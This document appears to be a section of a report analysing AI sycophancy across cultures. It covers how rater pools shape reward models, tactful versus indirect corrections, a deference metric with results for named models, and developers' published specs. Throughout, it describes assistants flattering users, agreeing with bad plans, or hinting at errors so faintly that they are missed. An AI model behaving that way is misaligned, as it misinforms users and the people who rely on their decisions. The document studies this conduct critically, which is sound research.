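### Pooling raters with different preferences

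Developers usually combine comparisons from many raters to train one reward model. Suppose raters see two replies to a user with a bad plan, one that agrees with the plan and one that objects. A reward model gives each reply a number. The usual formula links the gap between the two numbers to how often raters choose the agreeable reply:

share choosing the agreeable reply = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

The gap is measured on the logit scale, where zero means an even split. If one group of raters prefers the agreeable reply by 0.2 on this scale and another group prefers it by 0.8, the formula implies that 55% of the first group and 69% of the second will choose it.

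If the developer mixes the groups equally, raters choose the agreeable reply in 62% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.49. If 80% of the comparisons come from the group with the weaker preference, raters choose the agreeable reply in 58% of them, and the gap is 0.31. In both cases, the reward model learns a single gap and does not distinguish between the two groups.

How the assistant then behaves depends on how strongly the developer trains it for high rewards. If it gave each reply half the time before training, light training makes it give the agreeable reply as often as the raters chose it, and heavier training multiplies the gap, here by ten.

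| Who rated the replies | Reward gap | Agreeable replies after light training | After heavier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker preference only | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| Stronger preference only | 0.80 | 69% | Nearly 100% |
| Equal mix | 0.49 | 62% | 99% |
| 80% weaker, 20% stronger | 0.31 | 58% | 96% |

With an equal mix and light training, everyone gets the agreeable reply 62% of the time, which is seven percentage points more often than the first group chose it and seven points less often than the second group did. With the 80/20 mix, the rate is three points above the first group's preference and eleven points below the second's.

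After heavier training, both groups get the agreeable reply almost every time, although the first group chose the objection 45% of the time. In this example, the strength of training affects sycophancy much more than the cultural difference does.

The mix of raters matters far more if the groups prefer different replies. Suppose the first group prefers the objection by 0.4, so that only 40% choose the agreeable reply, and the second group still prefers agreement by 0.8. An equal mix gives a gap of 0.18 in favour of agreement, while a mix with 80% from the first group gives a gap of 0.16 in favour of the objection. After the heavier training, the assistant would agree with the user's bad plan 86% of the time with the equal mix and 16% with the 80/20 mix. Developers therefore most need to know whether any large group of raters prefers to hear objections, which existing data can't establish.

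A real reward model also reads the user's message, which may reveal the group. If mostly Indian raters judge the Hindi conversations and mostly German raters the German ones, the model can learn a different gap for each language. This will be harder in English, since a message from Lagos may look much like one from London.

Kirk and colleagues used real ratings to test the effect of the mix of raters. They repeatedly drew small groups of participants, picked each group's favourite model, and checked how well it suited other people. When the group was all men, for example, the chosen model tended to suit everyone else less well. Even the best single model for the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the few models that person saw.

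Developers could instead train a separate reward model for each country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this with PRISM data for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. These countries' power distance scores range from 13 (Israel) to 81 (Mexico), so giving all seven models the same pairs of agreeing and objecting replies would be an easy first test of whether raters reward agreement differently. The results might be noisy, because PRISM is too small for training country-specific models according to *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another dataset of preferences from several countries. Community Alignment has more data, including 53,988 examples from India and 32,648 from Brazil in conversations that the raters started themselves.

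### Where raters live

Which of these mixes is realistic depends on where developers find their raters, and they disclose little about this. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that the training of commercial models lacks transparency and that the people who supply preferences have often been online workers, technology workers and university students from Western countries.

Meta's release of Community Alignment gives more information about its raters than most releases do. Zhang and colleagues name the five countries and report that a data labelling company recruited the raters and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They also created a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. An early public dataset from Anthropic contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, all in English. It doesn't link choices to the people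 who made them, so nobody can use it to check whether raters from different places rewarded agreement differently. Both are public research datasets, so neither shows who rates answers for the assistants that these companies sell today.

Ratings may depend on the instructions raters receive as well as the countries they come from. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave participants no guidelines about what makes a good answer, but commercial developers often do. OpenAI asked raters for InstructGPT, an early assistant, to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. A paid rater acts as the AI's superior but is subordinate to the company that wrote the guidelines. If the guidelines tell raters to penalize flattery, those who defer most to their employer may penalize it most, even if they would enjoy it from their own assistant.

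## Whether AI systems should disagree differently in different cultures

Even if raters in India and Germany turned out to want different amounts of agreement, developers would still have to decide whether to provide them. The answer depends on how the assistant's corrections would change, because only some ways of correcting people leave them aware of the mistake.

### Substance and manner

Suppose a senior manager asks an assistant to polish a slide for tomorrow's board meeting. According to the slide, the company loses only 3% of its customers a year. In the spreadsheet she has attached, the figure is 3% a month, which comes to about 31% over a year (1 − 0.97¹²). The assistant could reply in any of these ways:

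| Manner | Reply |
|---|---|
| Blunt | "The figure is wrong. You lose 3% of your customers a month, or about 31% a year." |
| Tactful but clear | "The slide is easy to follow. One figure needs to change before the board sees it: the loss is 3% a month, not a year, so about 31% a year." |
| Indirect | "This is a very strong slide. Some directors may be curious about the period the customer figures cover." |

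The substance of a reply is the information in it, here that the figure is wrong and what the right one is. Its manner is how directly the assistant conveys this, with how much praise and in what order. The blunt and tactful replies differ only in manner. The indirect reply contains no false statement about the figure, but a busy manager will probably miss the correction and present the wrong number.

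The phrasing of a disagreement can therefore change what it communicates, if the reader misses the point. A practical test is whether the intended reader, reading at normal speed, would realize that the figure is wrong. English and German speakers in *Pushback in a Haystack* often missed indirect corrections, but the same hints may be obvious to other readers.

Order may matter too. Models sometimes affirm a statement, object to it and then affirm it again, which the same paper calls a "compliment sandwich". It is not yet known whether this works in conversations with AI, but studies in workplaces and schools suggest it may not.

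Praise can also be part of the substance. If the slide is confusing, "easy to follow" is false, although the manager may notice it no more than the "Dear" at the top of a letter if everyone around her opens with a compliment. Du and colleagues distinguish sycophancy about facts, evaluations and feelings, so an assistant that corrects the 3% but admires a hopeless plan is still being sycophantic. They also describe sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much, either by flattering her self-image or by sparing her a correction she needs, and the indirect reply does both.

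### Measuring engagement apart from agreement

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* offers a way to measure receptiveness and sycophancy separately. Psychologists use "conversational receptiveness" for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. A receptive critic might understand why someone likes a poem and still think it has serious flaws, a combination the paper calls "receptive independence".

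A receptive reply can score as flattery on common tests of social sycophancy. Researchers used Reddit posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where the top-ranked comment said they were. They scored replies that agreed the poster was wrong for four signs of social sycophancy: validation, indirectness, positivity and acceptance of the user's framing. They also scored how receptive each reply was, and the two scores correlated at 0.64.

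The researchers then had a model reword the human comments to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply. A test that relies on these signs could therefore rate the tactful reply to the manager as more sycophantic than the blunt one, even though both contain the same correction.

To measure giving way, they presented each quarrel to a model twice, once from the user's perspective and once as a neutral account in the third person. A second model judged which answer put more blame on the person who had asked. The score is:

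deference = share of quarrels with less blame in the user's version + ½ × share with equal blame

For example, if a model blames the person less in the user's version of 20 quarrels out of 100, more in 10 and equally in 70, it scores 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55. A score of 0.5 means that hearing the user's side makes no difference on average.

The researchers tried to make models more receptive either by instructing them to be or by having them answer first and then reword the answer without changing its verdict.

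| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Instruction to be more receptive | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Answer first, then reword | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With the plain instruction, Claude switched from being slightly harder on users to favouring them. A score of 0.56 means that the quarrels in which it was easier on the user outnumbered those in which it was harsher by 12 in every 100. Rewording raised receptiveness by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, but hardly changed their verdicts.

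A developer who tells a model to be more courteous in Japanese might also unintentionally change its conclusions. It seems safer to have the model reach a conclusion before choosing how to word it.

The study covered only moral advice and didn't compare cultures. Participants thought people would be more likely to listen to the reworded replies, but the study didn't test whether readers still took in the verdict. This matters because receptive language includes hedging, which can make a correction easy to miss. The deference score also wouldn't detect a model that is equally wrong about both versions of a quarrel.

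### What developers' rules ask for

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version said models should be a "firm sounding board" rather than a flatterer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. The latest version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

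The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec drops most of the rules on style, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should adapt their style to people's preferences and follow relevant social and professional norms, but approach questions objectively by default. Users can request a one-sided answer, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one "merely from what it thinks they want to hear".

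This resembles the distinction between manner and substance. An assistant could learn from past conversations that the manager likes short, formal answers, but it could not conclude from her obvious pride in the slide that she would rather not hear about the 31%.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against two opposite faults. In the first, a model "optimizes for immediate approval", as it does when it gives the indirect reply. In the second, it privately decides what someone "really" wants, which could include deciding that a Korean executive would prefer not to be corrected. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding how plainly to correct someone who may find plainness rude is probably a difficult case.

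An example in an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) shows that OpenAI has not always equated honesty with bluntness. A user believes that television newscasters can read his thoughts. In OpenAI's preferred answer, the assistant says that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences, then asks about times when the newscasters didn't mention what he was thinking. It never tells him that he is wrong. The rule was to affirm a person's emotional experience without affirming an ungrounded belief.

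In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to be diplomatic in how it tells the truth, but not to give up honesty for the sake of diplomacy. It treats deliberately vague answers given to placate someone as a breach of honesty. An assistant that knew a manager's figure was wrong and only hinted at the error to keep her happy would break this rule.

These documents describe how the companies want their assistants to behave. Neither shows how the assistants actually treat users in different cultures, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

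### One standard of accuracy, with local manners

One position is that assistants should correct the same errors everywhere and adapt only their manner. Anthropic's rule on diplomacy and the idea of receptive independence both suggest this, although neither is specifically about national cultures. Helmreich and colleagues took a similar view of pilots. They objected to teaching American assertiveness unchanged in other countries, but still wanted crews everywhere to catch errors.

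The argument for this position is that the harm an error does doesn't depend on etiquette. If the directors turn down a plan to keep customers because they wrongly think only 3% leave each year, the company loses the same amount of money in Jakarta as in Copenhagen. The manager also loses face in front of the people whose opinion matters most to her. A private correction the evening before the meeting is kinder than silence, even by the standards of a culture that values face highly.

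It is difficult to decide what counts as a correction. A developer in California may regard "the figure is wrong" as the honest answer and anything softer as a compromise, but this preference for directness is also a local norm. Bond and Smith similarly suggested that "conformity" might be better described as tact. If managers in some country reliably understand a question about the reporting period as "check this number", a test that counts only explicit refutation as a correction would wrongly fail the indirect reply. Judging replies by what their readers understand rather than by their wording would mostly avoid this problem. It would also mark down a blunt reply if readers took offence and stopped reading.

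Accuracy is also a harder standard to apply to questions with no factual answer. In 27% of the cases where both the top Reddit comment and the model had blamed the person who asked, participants in the receptiveness experiment still sided with that person. These disagreements are not necessarily mistakes, and people in different cultures may well disagree more.

Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to turn down a job his father had arranged for him. What he owes his father depends partly on what his family and community expect, so good advice in Lagos may differ from good advice in Stockholm without being any more deferential. A developer can at least require that the verdict not change merely because the user wants it to. Comparing the two versions of a quarrel roughly measures this.

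### Adapting to local norms more fully

An assistant that adapted more fully would also vary whether it objects at all. Where a junior employee would not correct a director unasked, the assistant might polish the slide and mention the figure only if the manager asked for a check. None of the developers or researchers discussed here defends this position outright, though Bond and Smith's remark gives it some support.

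The best argument for AI systems adapting how they disagree to local norms is respect for the people who hold those norms. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, now influence how a great many people receive criticism. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". People who live by a norm of restraint might reasonably ask why their assistants should ignore it. They may also know better than a foreign company which objections their colleagues will listen to.

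However, a norm of restraint works because people also have other ways to deal with a mistake. A deputy who only hints at the mistake in a meeting can raise it again over lunch, ask a friend of the manager's to mention it, or quietly correct the slide. An AI assistant often has only one reply. If it copies the hint without the follow-up, the manager gets less help than a tactful local deputy would have given.

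GLOBE's surveys suggest that people in steep hierarchies may want flatter ones, so an assistant that copies current practice may reinforce habits that many people there dislike. The people who would gain most from frankness, such as a junior employee checking a boss's instructions, may have had the least influence over local norms.

Other people rely on the answer too. The directors and the employees whose jobs depend on the directors' decision never agreed to be misinformed out of courtesy to the manager. Adapting more fully to the user's culture is easier to defend when the consequences fall only on the user, for example when someone shares a poem written for pleasure and doesn't ask for criticism.

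### Adapting to the individual

A third approach is to ignore nationality and adapt to each person. OpenAI's current rules come closest to this, since they tell models to learn a user's preferences from conversations, memories and other context. According to Mowshowitz, they also warn models not to overgeneralize from that context.

A country's average is a poor guide to what an individual prefers. Average cultural values typically differ between countries by about half a standard deviation. If average preferences for gentle correction differed by that much between two countries, a gentle default in one and a blunt default in the other would suit about 60% of people in each. Using the same default in both would suit 50% of people overall.

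Those 40% might also have good reason to feel insulted. A Malaysian engineer who wants frank criticism but gets hints because of a stereotype about where she lives is getting worse service. She may never find out, since she can't see the answer a Dane would have received.

The weakness of this approach is that an assistant has to choose a manner before it knows much about a new user, and a manner that seems neutral to the developer may just be the developer's own. In Japanese, even a short sentence usually involves choosing a level of politeness. The language of the request is probably a fair basis for that choice, because a user who writes in Japanese can expect ordinary Japanese courtesy, but that doesn't mean the user wants more agreement.

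Adapting to individuals can also reintroduce sycophancy. If the manager is pleased whenever the assistant praises her and curt whenever it objects, a system that learns from her reactions will learn to stop objecting. OpenAI's rule against inferring a perspective from what people want to hear is aimed at this problem, but it may be difficult to train a model to learn how someone prefers to hear disagreement without also learning that she prefers agreement. People who are used to deferring may also be the least likely to tell an assistant to be more frank.

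A reasonable compromise is to let people choose how an AI system corrects them, but have it tell them about factual errors by default. The manager could ask for gentle or blunt corrections, and she would learn about the 31% either way.

### What to measure before setting norms by region

A developer who still wanted regional defaults would first need to know what readers understand. The developer could randomly assign the three replies to the manager among people in each region, in their own language, and then ask them to prepare the slide. The developer could count how many changed the figure and how many could explain what was wrong with it. Asking which reply they liked best would also be useful, but it wouldn't show whether they had noticed the error.

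Such experiments need to be large. Suppose 50% of readers in one region notice an indirect correction and 60% in another do. Detecting this difference takes about 385 people per region, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Showing that indirectness does more harm in one region than in another takes more people, because the developer must compare the gap between indirect and blunt replies across regions. Detecting a ten-point difference in that gap takes roughly 780 people in each of the four groups, one for each reply style in each region. The groups in *Pushback in a Haystack* had about 25 people each.

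The developer would also need to know how much people differ within each region, including by age, sex and seniority. An average can hide a large minority who want the opposite, and a sample of managers might approve of deference that their staff would rather not show.

The developer could also test whether the local manner changes the model's judgment by presenting the same claim as the user's own and as a stranger's, with and without the instruction to be courteous, in every language. If the model corrects the stranger but not the user, or does so only when told to be courteous, the instruction has changed its judgment as well as its manner.

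Being too indirect is also a worse mistake than being too blunt. A manager who gets a blunter answer than she would like may be annoyed, but one who gets too faint a hint may mislead her board. A developer could set the same minimum for understanding everywhere, for example that 95% of readers know the figure is wrong, and then use the wording that is most popular locally among those that meet it.

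The developer should compare the regional default with asking each user early on how they like to be corrected. If asking suits people at least as well, the developer has little reason to guess their preferences from where they live.
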